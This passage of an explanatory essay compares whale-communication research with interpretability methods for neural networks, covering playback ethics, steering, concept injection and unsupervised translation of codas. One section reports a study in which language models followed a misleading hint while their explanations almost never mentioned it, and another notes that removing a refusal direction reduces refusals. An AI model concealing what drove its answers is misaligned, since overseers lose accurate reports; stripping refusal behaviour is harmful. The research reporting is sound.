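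Whales have responded to playback by falling silent, swimming away and charging boats, according to Fishman. Twain, a humpback whale, began to make wheezy blows partway through a playback exchange, which McCowan takes as a sign of agitation. The Safina Center's *“Conversing” With a Humpback Whale Named Twain* mentions "possible frustration" as the team kept playing the same call. Researchers could decide in advance which behaviour will end a trial, so that they don't keep playing calls to a whale that may be agitated.

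Playing codas to whales raises a further problem because researchers can't read the messages they would be sending. If 5R1 identifies an individual, playing it might send a whale in search of a companion who isn't there. This is roughly what happened to the elephants that approached a speaker. It may be acceptable occasionally, but hardly as a routine practice in a population as vulnerable as the one in the eastern Caribbean.

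Project CETI's scientists hope that a better version of WhAM would let them run many of these playback experiments on the model first, which could spare whales poor or pointless stimuli. But WhAM learned from recordings of codas, without records of how the whales that heard them responded. At best, it could predict which sounds tend to follow a coda, but not whether a whale would approach, dive or panic, so it can't replace whales in experiments that test their responses.

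### Patching, steering and ablation

Researchers who study networks use three main kinds of intervention. Let *h* be the activation at some layer and token while the model processes an input *x*.

Activation patching replaces it with the activation from another input, *x*′, at the same layer:

*h*(*x*) → *h*(*x*′)

This resembles playing a recorded call, since the inserted activation is one that the network really produced, but in a different situation.

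Steering adds a constructed vector *v*, with a strength α:

*h* → *h* + α*v*

Researchers often construct *v* by averaging the activations for two contrasting sets of inputs and subtracting one average from the other, so intervening with *v* is closer to playing a synthetic call than a recorded one.

Ablation removes a feature. If *d* is the feature's direction, scaled to length 1, then

*h* → *h* − (*h* · *d*)*d*,

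where *h* · *d* measures how strongly the feature is present. There is no good equivalent in playback. Biologists can cut a click out of a recording before they play it, but they can't remove a coda from a live exchange between whales.

Suppose a model is completing "The Colosseum is in the city of". Its activation is (2, −1, 3, 0.5), and the later layers add the first two numbers. A positive total favours "Rome" and a negative one favours "Paris", so the total of 1 here gives "Rome". Patching uses the activation (−1, −1, 2, 1) from the same sentence about the Eiffel Tower. Steering uses *v* = (−0.8, 0, 0, 0.6), a direction from Rome towards Paris, with strength α = 2. Ablation removes the same direction. The last row adds a control direction, (−0.6, 0, 0.8, 0), at the same strength.

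| Intervention | New activation | Score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, −1, 3, 0.5) | 1 | |
| Patching | (−1, −1, 2, 1) | −2 | −3 |
| Steering | (0.4, −1, 3, 1.7) | −0.6 | −1.6 |
| Ablation | (0.96, −1, 3, 1.28) | −0.04 | −1.04 |
| Steering with the control | (0.8, −1, 4.6, 0.5) | −0.2 | −1.2 |

Steering along *v* changes the answer from Rome to Paris, but this does not by itself confirm that *v* is a direction for the city. Suppose the researchers repeat the procedure with the labels "Rome" and "Paris" shuffled, and the resulting control direction, which carries no information about either city, also changes the answer. In this case, only 0.4 of the 1.6 points, a quarter of the effect, depends on having the right labels.

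### Effects without a feature, and features without an effect

In the example, the third number doesn't affect the score. Even if it perfectly tracked some property of the input, such as whether the sentence mentions a building, changing it would do nothing. This also happens in trained networks. In *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, Menon, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) trained language models on artificial languages with known grammars. Sparse autoencoders found features that matched properties of the input, but some of these features had little causal effect on what the model did. Similarly, a classifier can use cues in a coda that whales may ignore.

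Conversely, an intervention can have an effect that has little to do with the feature, for example because the change is too large. Steering with α = 20 in the example would give (−14, −1, 3, 12.5), which may be unlike anything the later layers received during training. If the output then changes, the disruption may be the cause, rather than the meaning of the direction. Similarly, a whale that fled from a coda played at ten times its natural loudness might be reacting only to the noise. The same caution applies to the Golden Gate Bridge experiment and to the extreme values used on the coda generator, so it helps to look for the effect at ordinary strengths first.

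Patching is safer in this respect, but a real activation can still be out of place in a new sentence, just as a real coda can be when played in the wrong situation. Any foreign activation might disturb the output, so a suitable control is to run two more patches, one from an input that differs only in the property under test and one from a neutral input.

*What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) shows how much the choice of control can matter. The experiment gave four language models multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint stating that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. In three models, the hint raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. Yet in three of the four, explanations of the answers mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. Eftekharizadeh wanted to know whether the models used the hint while explaining their answers, even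 without mentioning it.

In one model, a direction in the activations almost perfectly predicted which option the hint had named (R² of 0.95, where 1 is perfect). In all three repetitions, editing the activations along this direction affected the explanation more than editing them along a random direction with similar geometry. But Eftekharizadeh also fitted a direction to scrambled labels by the same procedure, and editing along it reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect.

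The rule for judging such results is the one used in the table:

specificity = Δ(*I*₁) − Δ(*I*₀)

Here Δ(*I*₁) is the effect of the tested intervention and Δ(*I*₀) is the effect of its control. A random direction is often too weak a control, much as random clicks are too weak a null model for codas. The fitting procedure may favour directions the model is sensitive to, whatever the labels are, and a random direction doesn't go through that procedure.

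One more model did pass on one measure, but its test edits and control edits differed in size, which is like playing the control coda more quietly than the test coda. Eftekharizadeh fixed the controls and decision rules before looking at the final test data, as biologists should do with their predictions, and reported both the pass and the difference in size.

The models may have used the hint in a way the interventions missed, so the failed tests do not show that the models ignored it while explaining themselves. Likewise, a whale that does not answer a coda may still have heard and understood it.

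### Asking the model what it notices

Researchers can also ask a language model whether it notices an intervention. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) added vectors representing particular concepts to the activations of Anthropic's Claude models, a method called concept injection. Lindsey told the models that researchers might inject a thought and asked whether they noticed one. At the best layer and injection strength, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought and named it correctly about 20% of the time. It very rarely reported one when nothing had been injected.

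Naming the injected concept is weak evidence that the model noticed anything, because a vector for "bread" makes the word "bread" more likely in any sentence. But the model sometimes reported an injected thought before it had mentioned the concept, so it could not have inferred the injection from its own words. Steering might also make a model more inclined to answer yes to everything, so Lindsey checked for this by asking unrelated questions whose correct answer was no.

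In *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source*, Hahami, Jain and Sinha (2025) got the same 20% with Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model. But performance collapsed when they changed the task slightly, for example by asking the model to pick the injected concept from a list. The model was much better at judging the strength of the injection, choosing correctly among four levels up to 70% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

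This suggests that the smaller model can detect a disturbance and its size better than it can identify the content. A whale can likewise notice an odd noise from a speaker without recognising it as a call. The result doesn't show what larger models do, but it makes a correct answer to one prompt less convincing as evidence that a model has identified the content. Researchers would learn more by varying the question as well as the concept, just as biologists should vary their recordings.

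### What a response can establish

Researchers can repeat an experiment on a network exactly, which removes some of the hardest problems of playback. When testing elephants, Pardo and colleagues had to wait at least a week between playbacks and could not ensure that an elephant was in the same mood on both days.

But exact repetition makes pseudoreplication easier. Running a model a thousand times on the same prompt with no randomness gives the same result every time, so it counts as one observation. A steering vector tested on 500 prompts is still only one vector, just as a recording played to 500 whales is still only one recording. Eftekharizadeh's 2,116 questions all used the same wording for the hint, so the results may not hold for other wordings. To support a general claim about a concept, researchers should build several vectors from separate sets of examples and test each on new inputs.

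A well-controlled effect also does not show what the feature represents. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) describes work by Arditi and colleagues, who found a direction linked to refusing requests. Removing it substantially reduced refusals, and adding it increased them. But the direction might represent harm, disapproval or just the start of a standard apology, since strengthening any of these could produce more refusals. The paper therefore distinguishes interpreting a representation from identifying and manipulating it.

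Researchers could narrow down the possible descriptions of the direction by testing inputs that fit some but not others. A news report about a poisoning involves harm but gives the model nothing to refuse, while a request for a phone number it doesn't have calls for an apology but involves no harm. If the direction were active for the report but not the request, harm would be the better description.

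## What a signal or a feature refers to

Well-chosen tests can rule out some descriptions of a coda or a direction in activations. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine argued in 1960 that no amount of testing would leave only one, even for a human language. If he was right, better data can't fully settle what a signal refers to. Most of the difficulty with codas and features, though, arises well before tests have ruled out all the descriptions they can.

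### Gavagai

Quine imagined a linguist who meets a speaker of an unknown language. A rabbit runs past, the speaker says "gavagai", and the linguist writes down "Lo, a rabbit" as a first guess. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains how the linguist would test this guess. After working out the words for yes and no, the linguist asks "Gavagai?" in other situations. The speaker says yes to a rabbit of another colour and no to an owl.

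A second linguist suspects that the speaker thinks of the world as made up of parts, and writes "Lo, an undetached rabbit part". Wherever there is a rabbit, there is also an undetached part of one, so every test that supports the first translation also supports the second. The same tests also support "a brief stage in the life of a rabbit".

The linguists could point to the rabbit's ear, then to its foot, and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one. A yes seems to favour the whole rabbit, but Quine replied that this inference assumes a translation of "is the same as". If the speaker's phrase means "is part of the same rabbit as", a yes is equally consistent with "gavagai" meaning a rabbit part. Philosophers still disagree about whether a better question would avoid this problem.

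Quine concluded that there is no fact about which translation is correct. Noam Chomsky objected that every scientific theory goes beyond its evidence, and nobody infers from this that there are no facts about trees. Quine answered that translation would remain open even after all the physical facts were settled, but his answer relies on the premise that only observable behaviour is relevant to meaning. Someone who rejects that premise could look in the speaker's brain for the difference between meaning rabbits and meaning rabbit parts. Interpretability researchers can do something similar because they can see everything inside a network, but they find a list of numbers, which also needs translating.

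Quine accepted that people translate successfully in practice. The linguist chooses "rabbit" by assuming that the speaker sees the world much as the linguist does. That assumption is sensible for another human but riskier for a sperm whale, which finds squid in the dark by listening for echoes.

*What Is It That You Don't Understand?* (Demichelis, 2024) applies Quine's argument to neural networks. Its example is an image classifier that learned to associate "wolf" with snow because all the wolves in its training pictures stood in snow. This problem is much easier than Quine's because researchers can show the network a wolf on grass and an empty snowfield, but nobody can show Quine's speaker a rabbit without its parts. Most open questions about codas and features resemble the wolf example, so new observations could settle them.

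### Three alarm calls

The best-known evidence of reference in animals comes from vervet monkeys, which have different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. In 1980, Robert Seyfarth, Dorothy Cheney and Peter Marler reported playing recordings of these calls to wild vervets in Kenya when no predator was around. The leopard alarm made monkeys on the ground run up into trees, the eagle alarm made them look up or run for cover, and the snake alarm made them look down.

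Biologists later called such signals functionally referential. Price, Wadewitz and colleagues (2015), in *Vervets revisited*, give the two criteria:

- Production: callers make the signal in response to a specific kind of thing or event.
- Perception: listeners respond to the signal as they would to the thing itself, even without other clues that it is there.

The word "functionally" leaves open what goes on in the caller's mind. It also leaves open whether an eagle alarm refers to a bird of prey, an escape plan or both, since the 1980 experiments are consistent with all three readings.

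Price, Seyfarth, Cheney and colleagues tested the production criterion. A statistical classifier identified the correct predator from the sound of the call for 98.7% of 235 alarm calls by 24 females. Accuracy fell to 71.4% when they added similar-sounding calls that females had made during fights within and between groups, partly because the classifier had to choose among five categories instead of three. But it also assigned some calls from fights between groups to eagles or snakes, and some from fights within a group to eagles. Of the females' three alarm calls, only the one for leopards clearly met the production criterion.

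In South Africa, male vervet monkeys barked both at leopards and at rival groups. The classifier distinguished barks at leopards from barks at rival groups only marginally better than chance (*p* < 0.1). *Context-dependent alarm responses in wild vervet monkeys* concludes that the tight links between particular calls and particular predators "have mostly dissolved".

The calls may partly reflect how the caller feels. Price and colleagues suggest that a snake and a rival group might both provoke a mixture of aversion and aggression, which produces the call. In some anecdotes, vervets gave their leopard calls when an eagle swooped at them, which would make sense if those calls expressed high arousal.

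A study that recorded only encounters with predators would have found the 98.7% figure but missed any use of the signal in other situations. Coda researchers could make the same mistake if they studied codas made near ships but not those made in other stressful situations. Somebody who labelled a model's feature using only the few texts that activate it most strongly could make it too.

### Influence or information

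Some biologists reject the idea that calls stand for things. Drew Rendall, Michael Owren and Michael Ryan argued in *What Do Animal Signals Mean?* (2009) that calls work by influencing listeners. A sudden, harsh noise startles a monkey, and a monkey that often hears a certain noise just before an eagle appears learns to react to the noise. Neither process requires the caller to tell the listener anything. According to *Meaning attribution in the West African green monkey* (Price and Fischer, 2013), the general consensus is that animal callers and listeners do not share a representation, and that attributing mental states to one another is not why animals call.

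Seyfarth and colleagues replied in *The Central Importance of Information in Studies of Animal Communication* (2010) that a sound's physical effect can't explain how flexibly listeners respond, for example when their response depends on who called. To explain this, biologists have to consider what a listener can infer from the call.

Some experiments support the reply. Vervets make several types of call during encounters between groups. Price and colleagues report that vervets that had got used to one type also stopped responding to another that sounded different. Captive rhesus monkeys treated two different-sounding calls for favourite foods as equivalent. If only the sound mattered, the new call should have renewed the animals' interest. The evidence from recordings of the rhesus brain is less clear. One study found neurons that grouped calls by referent, while another found that neurons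 responded mainly to the acoustics.

The two sides are easier to reconcile if we consider callers and listeners separately. A monkey may call because it is frightened, and a listener may still learn from the call that there is a leopard, much as people learn of a fire from smoke. One call can also have several uses. Male baboons give a "wahoo" call at predators, and *Sex differences in the acoustic structure of terrestrial alarm calls* notes that they also use it in contests with other males and that it carries cues to the caller's identity. We may therefore be wrong to expect every coda to have one referent.

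### A world in common

People can see some of what sperm whales might be calling about. They can follow a whale as it dives, meets a companion or encounters a ship, and compare the codas it makes each time. WhaleLM already does something similar for dives. *Could AI Help Humanity Understand Whales?* (Hulick, 2025) describes a birth that researchers witnessed off Dominica in 2023.

Dives are the most practical place to start because they happen often. A coda made before a dive might refer to the dive, the calf staying at the surface or the separation from a companion. These usually occur together, but not always, so researchers can compare the codas of whales that dive with and without a calf nearby.

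A birth is more distinctive but very rare. Even if the whales make many codas during a birth, those codas all come from one event, and a pattern in them might reflect the crowd of excited relatives rather than the birth itself. It is also hard to tell whether codas refer to companions, because codas contain cues to the caller's own identity and social unit, whatever else they may be about.

This approach works only for things that are present when the whales call. If two whales exchanged codas about squid from the day before, observers would see nothing that matched the codas. The rhythm of the codas might even correlate with something irrelevant, such as the time of day when whales tend to socialise.

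### Codas near ships

Project CETI's July 2026 vessel study tried to link codas to one such thing, the presence of ships. According to Kemeny, the researchers, led by Roee Diamant of the University of Haifa, identified ships from the recordings and from an online database of vessel positions. They then looked for differences in the codas and tested whether machine learning models could detect a ship from the codas alone.

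The models could do so. When ships were present, the intervals between clicks were shorter, a-codas were more common, and the researchers found it harder to tell a-codas from i-codas. In Yogev Israeli (2026), *שיחות קצרות* ("Short Conversations"), Diamant calls the result the first systematic proof that vessel noise affects the behaviour of sperm whales. That claim is too strong for an observational study, because the researchers did not control which whales were exposed to ships.

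The increase in a-codas could be a measurement artifact. The tags on the whales record engine noise along with the codas, and noise that hid one of an i-coda's two formants could make it look like an a-coda. The clicks are loud at such close range, so the noise may not matter much. Researchers could test this by adding recorded engine noise to codas from quiet days, classifying them again, and counting how many i-codas turn into a-codas. The same test would show whether the models had detected ships partly from traces of engine noise in the codas. For anyone who rejects the vowel categories altogether, as Luke Rendell did in Science News, the shorter intervals are the main finding that remains.

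The mix of coda types is another possible explanation. Beguš and colleagues found that i-codas are less common in some rhythms than in others. If whales near ships made more codas of a short type that is mostly a-codas, both results could appear even if no whale changed how it made each type. Whales also differ in pace, so the 1,398 codas from 15 whales are not independent observations. The most convincing comparison would use codas of one type from the same whale at similar depths, with and without a ship nearby.

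Even if the results survive all these checks, a ship could cause a change in codas without being what the codas are about. People on a noisy train raise their voices on the phone, and a program could probably detect the train from the loudness alone, but most of the phone calls are about something else. Gašper Beguš told Kemeny that the change in vowels might be "the first glimpse of meaning", but the whales could also be adjusting their codas to the noise, or be under stress. Israeli reports that the study focused on properties of calls that earlier research had linked to stress.

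The table compares what we would expect if the whales were only adjusting to noise with what we would expect if the changed codas referred to ships.

| Situation | Adjusting to noise | Referring to ships |
|---|---|---|
| Loud wind, no ship | Codas change | No change |
| Silent ship that the whales have noticed | No change | Codas change |
| Engine noise from a speaker, no ship | Codas change | Codas change, at least at first |
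| Playback of the changed codas in quiet water | No response specific to ships | Listeners act as if a ship were near |

The wind test is not fully decisive, because whales may adjust to one noise and not to another without referring to either. University of Queensland (2023) reports that humpback whales sing louder in wind noise but not in boat noise, although the two have similar frequencies. Stress is harder to separate from reference, because a silent ship might also alarm a whale. Recording codas when killer whales are nearby would help, since killer whales should also cause stress. The playback in the last row would test the perception criterion, which the vessel study did not address.

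### Senders and receivers

In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis modeled how signals get their meaning as a simple game. A sender sees the state of the world and chooses a signal. A receiver sees only the signal and chooses an act, and both benefit if the act suits the state. Vervets could succeed by barking for leopards and coughing for eagles, with listeners climbing trees after a bark and hiding after a cough. They would do equally well with the two calls swapped, as long as the listeners swapped their responses too. A signal's meaning depends on how both senders and receivers use it, so neither the sound nor the sender can fix it alone.

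Brian Skyrms showed in *Signals* (2010) that codes like this can arise through evolution or trial and error, without anybody agreeing on them. Skyrms measured a signal's content by how much it changes the probability of each state:

content of signal *s* about state *i* = log₂ [*P*(*i* given *s*) / *P*(*i*)]

If leopards and eagles are equally likely and 90% of barks are for leopards, a bark has 0.85 bits of content about leopards (log₂ of 0.9/0.5) and −2.32 bits about eagles. The formula also works for acts. If monkeys climb and hide equally often overall but climb after 90% of barks, a bark also has 0.85 bits of content about climbing, so "leopard" and "climb" are equally good translations in such a simple code.

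By this measure, almost every signal has some content. Suppose ships are present for 20% of codas, and a-codas make up 65% of codas without a ship and 75% of codas with one. Hearing an a-coda would raise the probability of a ship from 20% to about 22%, which gives the coda 0.16 bits of content about ships. It would also have some content about the whale's depth and identity, and about anything else that correlates with the coda's vowel.

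Nicholas Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) offers a way to decide which of the conditions that correlate with a signal the signal represents. On this account, roughly, it represents the condition that explains why relying on the signal has led to success that evolution or learning favoured. A bark may correlate with leopards, frightened monkeys and birds taking flight. But climbing a tree when they heard it saved monkeys because there were leopards, so the bark represents leopards.

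By this standard, a coda would represent a ship only if other whales used it to guide behavior that succeeded because a ship was there, such as moving out of the ship's path. Michelle Fournet, an acoustic ecologist who was not involved in the vessel study, says in Kemeny's article that the key question is whether the changes help the whale. A benefit to the whale would not be enough to show that the codas refer to ships, because shorter codas might help by getting through the noise and could still mean the same thing as in quiet water.

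### When the receiver is another layer

The sender–receiver model can also describe a neural network. An earlier layer is the sender, its activation is the signal, the later layers are the receivers, and success is a lower training error. Researchers can then ask what an activation represents without attributing intentions to a layer, but some of the differences between networks and animals matter.

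Animals have their own interests. If male vervets bark partly to impress rivals, as Price and colleagues think possible, listeners have a reason to distrust some barks. A model's layers have no separate interests, because training adjusts them all to reduce the same error. An activation can be wrong, but there is no reason to expect one layer to mislead another for its own benefit.

Training also adjusts the layers together, so their code can be unique to one network. Suppose an activation is (3, 4), and the next layer multiplies the first number by 1 and the second by 2 to get 11. If the activation were (4, 3) and the multipliers were 2 and 1, the result would still be 11. More generally, if the next layer computes *Wh* from an activation *h*, one can apply any reversible transformation *R* to the activation and undo it in the next layer:

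(*WR*⁻¹)(*Rh*) = *Wh*

The network behaves exactly as before, although every number in the activation may have changed, so a dictionary of activations may work for only one model. A young whale has much less freedom, because its codas have to work for adults that already use the clan's code. A dictionary of EC1 codas might therefore work for the whole clan.

Some features may track only a step in a computation. A network adding 47 and 38 might have a feature that becomes active when the last digits add up to ten or more, which makes the network carry a one. If this feature were most active on shopping receipts, somebody might mistakenly label it "prices", though it tracks a fact about the sum and not anything in a shop.

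Codas could help manage an exchange, as the word "over" does on the radio. An operator who says "over" means that the other person may speak, and the word doesn't refer to anything outside the conversation. The extra click that Sharma and colleagues call an ornament might work this way, since other whales were more likely to join in, pause or stop after it. If so, researchers who tried to match ornaments to dives and ships would find no correlation, or only a misleading one.

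### Whether model states refer to the world

Language models learn mostly from text, and philosophers and linguists disagree about whether this is enough for their words to refer to things. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning, because meaning connects language to something outside it. They imagine an octopus that taps a cable between two islands and learns to predict the messages people send along it. It can imitate small talk, but it can't give useful advice when an islander asks how to fight off a bear with some sticks.

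Today's models can give useful advice about bears, so the example no longer shows what text-trained systems will fail to do. But the question about reference remains, since good advice could come from detailed knowledge of what people write. A network trained only on codas also resembles the octopus. It might learn to continue an exchange perfectly without its users finding out what the codas were about.

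In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024), Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue that a model's words might refer to things through the people whose text it learned from. Someone who knows almost nothing about the mathematician Peano, and is wrong about the rest, can still refer to him by name because the name has a history of use that leads back to him. A model's words might refer in the same way. This argument doesn't extend easily to directions in a model's activations, because nobody used them before training created them.

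For activations, Shea's approach is more useful. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) that a model's internal states can refer to the world if they carry information about it and training has favoured them for doing so. Training that rewards true answers plausibly does this. Training to predict text is a harder case, because a state that tracks what people write about Paris may do as well as one that tracks Paris. These two kinds of state differ where many people write something false. If a model has one state that follows the popular error and another that follows the truth, and uses the second when asked for the facts, this is some evidence that the second state is about more than the text.

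A network can also represent something that its training data never describe. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it a board. They could work out the position of the pieces from its activations. When they edited the activations to fit a different position, the network predicted moves that were legal in the new position. On Shea's account, these activations represent the board because their match with the board explains why the predictions succeed. No physical board was involved, however, so the result doesn't show contact with the physical world.

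Training on human text makes a language model more likely to have features for things people care about, such as bridges and apologies, because these features help it predict what people write. Whales don't learn from human text, but they breathe air, raise young and avoid danger as people do, and a language model does not. Researchers who apply charity, in Quine's sense, can therefore assume a shared vocabulary with models, and a shared environment and some shared needs with whales. Either assumption may fail for representations that have no human counterpart.

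### Codes that artificial agents invent

Artificial agents that invent their own code are an intermediate case. Researchers can train two agents to solve a task together by exchanging messages that start out meaningless. The agents don't learn from human text, so their code need not resemble a human language, but the researchers built the environment and know everything in it.

Jacob Andreas, who later co-wrote the whale roadmap, worked on translating such codes with Anca Dragan and Dan Klein in *Translating Neuralese* (2017). They had no parallel text. Their solution was to treat a message and an English phrase as equivalent if both would lead a listener to the same beliefs about the speaker's situation. Let *B*(*z*) be the probabilities that a listener should assign to the possible situations after receiving message *z*. The best translation is the phrase *w* with the smallest average difference,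 over the situations the listener might be in:

translation of *z* = the *w* that minimises the average of KL(*B*(*z*) ‖ *B*(*w*))

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and is zero if they are the same.

Suppose a car could be heading to one of three places and, after hearing a message, a listener gives them probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The phrase "turning left" leads to probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and "I'm going" leads to one third each. The divergence is 0.05 bits for "turning left" and 0.66 bits for "I'm going", so the method chooses "turning left". A method that chose whatever people most often said in that situation might choose "I'm going", which gives the listener almost no information.

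Andreas, Dragan and Klein tested their method on games about colours and pictures of birds, and on a driving game in which players had to avoid a collision. They also proved that players who communicate through a good enough translation do almost as well as players who share a language.

The method avoids much of Quine's problem without solving it. "Rabbit" and "undetached rabbit part" lead to the same beliefs about everything a listener could observe, so either translation works. The list of possible situations matters more. In a driving game, the researchers know the list is complete. For whales, they would have to write the list themselves. If it included ships but not stress, the best available translation of a coda might be "ship" even if the coda had nothing to do with ships.

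Researchers often can't see what the speaker saw. *Decoding Communications with Partial Information* (Cope and McBurney, 2025) studies this problem on a small grid. A speaker knows the location of a goal, and a listener knows only its own location. The speaker sends a message, and the listener moves to the goal. An outside observer sees the message and the listener's moves, but neither location.

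The observer can still narrow down the goal by assuming that the listener takes the shortest route. On a four-by-four grid, suppose the listener moves right, right and up after a certain message. The goal must be in one of the two right-hand columns and one of the top three rows, which leaves six squares. If the listener moves left, up and up after the same message on another occasion, the goal must also be in one of the three left-hand columns and one of the top two rows, which leaves two squares. If it reaches the goal by moving down on a third occasion, the goal cannot be in the top row, so only one square remains.

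Cope and McBurney trained a network to make this kind of inference on a five-by-five grid. It identified the goal exactly for 12 of the 25 locations, was one step away for another 12, and was two steps away for the last. That is far better than guessing, and the errors suggest that the network learned which messages had similar meanings. But the test favoured the network, because its model of the listener's behaviour came from the same trained policy as the behaviour itself, and each message had one meaning regardless of context.

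Even in this simple game, one has to know what kind of message the speaker uses. Cope and McBurney compare a speaker who says "Go to tile 9!" with one who says "Go up!". The first message works for any shortest route, while the second works only if the listener follows a particular one. Similarly, it is uncertain whether an eagle alarm refers to the bird or to the escape.

To use the method on sperm whales, researchers would need a good model of what a whale wants and what a well-informed whale would do to get it. No such model exists for most of a whale's social life. Deep dives might be a reasonable place to start, because whales make codas as they set off, they are probably diving mainly for food, and tags on several whales could record where each one goes after the exchange.

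## Translation without parallel texts

Cope and McBurney's observer could watch the listener move, but researchers often have only a large collection of messages, with no record of how anyone responded. This can be enough to translate between two human languages, because when words occur together in one language, their translations tend to occur together in the other.

### Matching two tables

Suppose one person measures how similar three words are by counting how often they occur in the same sentences in a collection of English texts. Another person does the same with unrelated texts in an unknown language.

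| English | boat | bread | sea |
|---|---|---|---|
| boat | 1 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| bread | 0.3 | 1 | 0.1 |
| sea | 0.8 | 0.1 | 1 |

| Unknown | dak | mip | tor |
|---|---|---|---|
| dak | 1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| mip | 0.2 | 1 | 0.3 |
| tor | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1 |

There are six ways to match the words. To score a matching, we square the difference between the two similarities for each pair of words and add up the results. The total is lowest, at 0.02, if *dak* is "sea", *mip* is "bread" and *tor* is "boat". Swapping "boat" and "sea" gives 0.06, and the other four matchings give at least 0.42. So the best guess comes from the tables alone, without any sentences in both languages.

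This guess can easily fail, though. If "boat" and "sea" were equally similar to "bread", swapping them would not change the score, and longer texts wouldn't help. Larger vocabularies have fewer such ties but far too many possible matchings to try (ten words already have 3.6 million). Programs therefore usually represent each language's words as lists of numbers, treat these as points in a space, and look for a simple transformation between the two spaces, such as a rotation, which leaves all the similarities unchanged.

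Translation without parallel texts works best when both sets of texts are about the same things, as English and French news stories are. Sperm whale codas, whatever they are about, don't cover the same subjects as human news stories.

### Choosing a translator by its plausibility

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2022), in *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication*, try to do without that assumption. The four researchers, all affiliated with Project CETI, define a correct translation as the one a mermaid fluent in both English and whale would give. Where English has no words for something, she might have to say "something about echolocation". They define a translator's error as the share of texts on which it disagrees with her.

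Since there is no mermaid to ask, they judge a translator by a prior, which assigns each English text a probability of being a translation from whale. A language model could supply it. GPT-3, for example, rated "The calf nursed from its mother" over 1,000 times more likely than the same sentence with "father". If *f* is a translator, *x* a recorded text and ρ the prior, the method chooses the translator with the smallest value of

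sum over all recorded texts of log(1/ρ(*f*(*x*))).

A wrong translator may produce one plausible sentence, but to pass for a correct one it has to keep the whole text plausible. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a whale that has just come back from the reef and mentions the turtles there. If the translator writes "ocean basin" the first time and "reef" the second, GPT-3 rates the whole text about 10,000 times less likely than if it writes "reef" both times. Writing "ocean basin" both times barely raises the probability, presumably because turtles don't live that deep.

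To find out when this method should succeed, Goldwasser and colleagues analyse two simple models of language. In the knowledge graph model, every sentence states that one thing is related to another. Their example has three Welsh sentences, *bwytaodd siarc siarc*, *bwytaodd eog bennog* and *bwytaodd siarc eog*, and four English ones: sharks eat salmon, salmon eat herring, sharks eat sharks, and herring eat mysidacea (small crustaceans). *Bwytaodd* appears in every Welsh sentence, so it should be "eat". Only *siarc* appears twice in one sentence, as "sharks" does in English, so the two match. *Eog* is the only other animal that shares a sentence with *siarc*, so it is salmon, and *bennog* must be herring. These translations are nearly right, though *bwytaodd* means "ate".

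For larger random graphs, they prove that with at least 99% probability

error ≤ constant × [log *n* / (α²*d*) + (1/α)√(*r* log *n* / *m*)].

Here *n* is the number of things the prior covers, *r* the number the whales communicate about, *d* the average number of facts about each thing, and *m* the number of recorded sentences. The common ground, α, runs from 0, when the facts in the two languages are unrelated, to 1, when they agree completely. More recordings shrink only the part of the bound that contains *m*. The rest remains because some facts fit several translations equally well, as in the tie in the tables. If the common ground halves, keeping the same bound requires four times as many facts per thing and four times as many sentences.

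The bound also gets smaller as *d* grows, so a richer language is easier to translate, because a wrong translator has more chances to produce contradictions. Simulations with up to ten things in each language were consistent with this. However, the proven bound is much too loose to be useful at that size. With the constants from the full theorem, it is far above 100% for nine things even when the languages agree completely. The formula is therefore more useful for seeing which factors matter than for estimating how much data translating whale communication would require.

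The "common nonsense" model assumes no structure at all in the language. It assumes only that some texts, such as "I died 3 times tomorrow", are implausible in any language. If these make up a share α of all possible texts, *T* is the set of texts in the source language and |Θ| is the number of candidate translators, then

error ≤ constant × log|Θ| / (α × the smaller of *m* and |*T*|).

Suppose 10% of texts are nonsense and a translator gets 100 out of 500 texts wrong. Its chance of never producing nonsense is roughly 0.9 to the power of 100, or 1 in 38,000. Checking for nonsense would therefore be enough to catch one bad translator, but among a million of them, about 27 would pass. With 1,000 texts and 200 errors each, probably none would. Giving the translator more freedom adds more candidates, so researchers need more data to rule out the wrong ones.

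### How codas fit the assumptions

Goldwasser and colleagues present their theory as a first step and do not apply it to real codas. The theory requires the source language as text, and nobody knows yet how to write codas down. *Dual-Channel Contrastive Encoding of Sperm Whale Coda* (2026) treats rhythm and the frequencies within clicks as separate channels. If the frequencies matter and the transcript records only rhythm, messages that differ only in frequency will look identical, and no translator can tell them apart. Less data is available with sound included. The public recordings that Sinha and Chavan used contain 1,952 codas in 63 files.

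Even Sharma and colleagues' larger collection may be too small. A bare dictionary that matched each of their 143 frequent combinations of features to one of 1,000 English phrases would take about 1,400 yes-or-no choices to specify. Even if we generously assume that all 8,719 codas count as separate texts and that half of all wrong translations are nonsense, a translator that was wrong 10% of the time would make about 870 errors. It would escape detection only if all of them happened to make sense, which is as unlikely as winning 870 coin tosses in a row. Those odds are long enough to rule out the wrong translators only if specifying one takes fewer than about 870 choices, and the dictionary takes about 1,400. Repeated codas also add no new evidence, since the dictionary translates them the same way every time. The texts would have to be whole exchanges, and there are far fewer of those.

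It is also unclear whether codas carry enough information to translate this way. The common 1+1+3 coda may do little more than identify the clan. If so, "I belong to EC1", "I'm still here" and "good morning" would be about equally plausible translations wherever it occurs, and the prior couldn't be used to choose between them.

Common ground is the hardest assumption to check. A language model is trained on a great deal of text about whales, all of it written by people, including stories in which whales talk like people. It may therefore produce a translation that fits such a story instead of a correct one about, say, the quality of an echo.

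### The shuffle test

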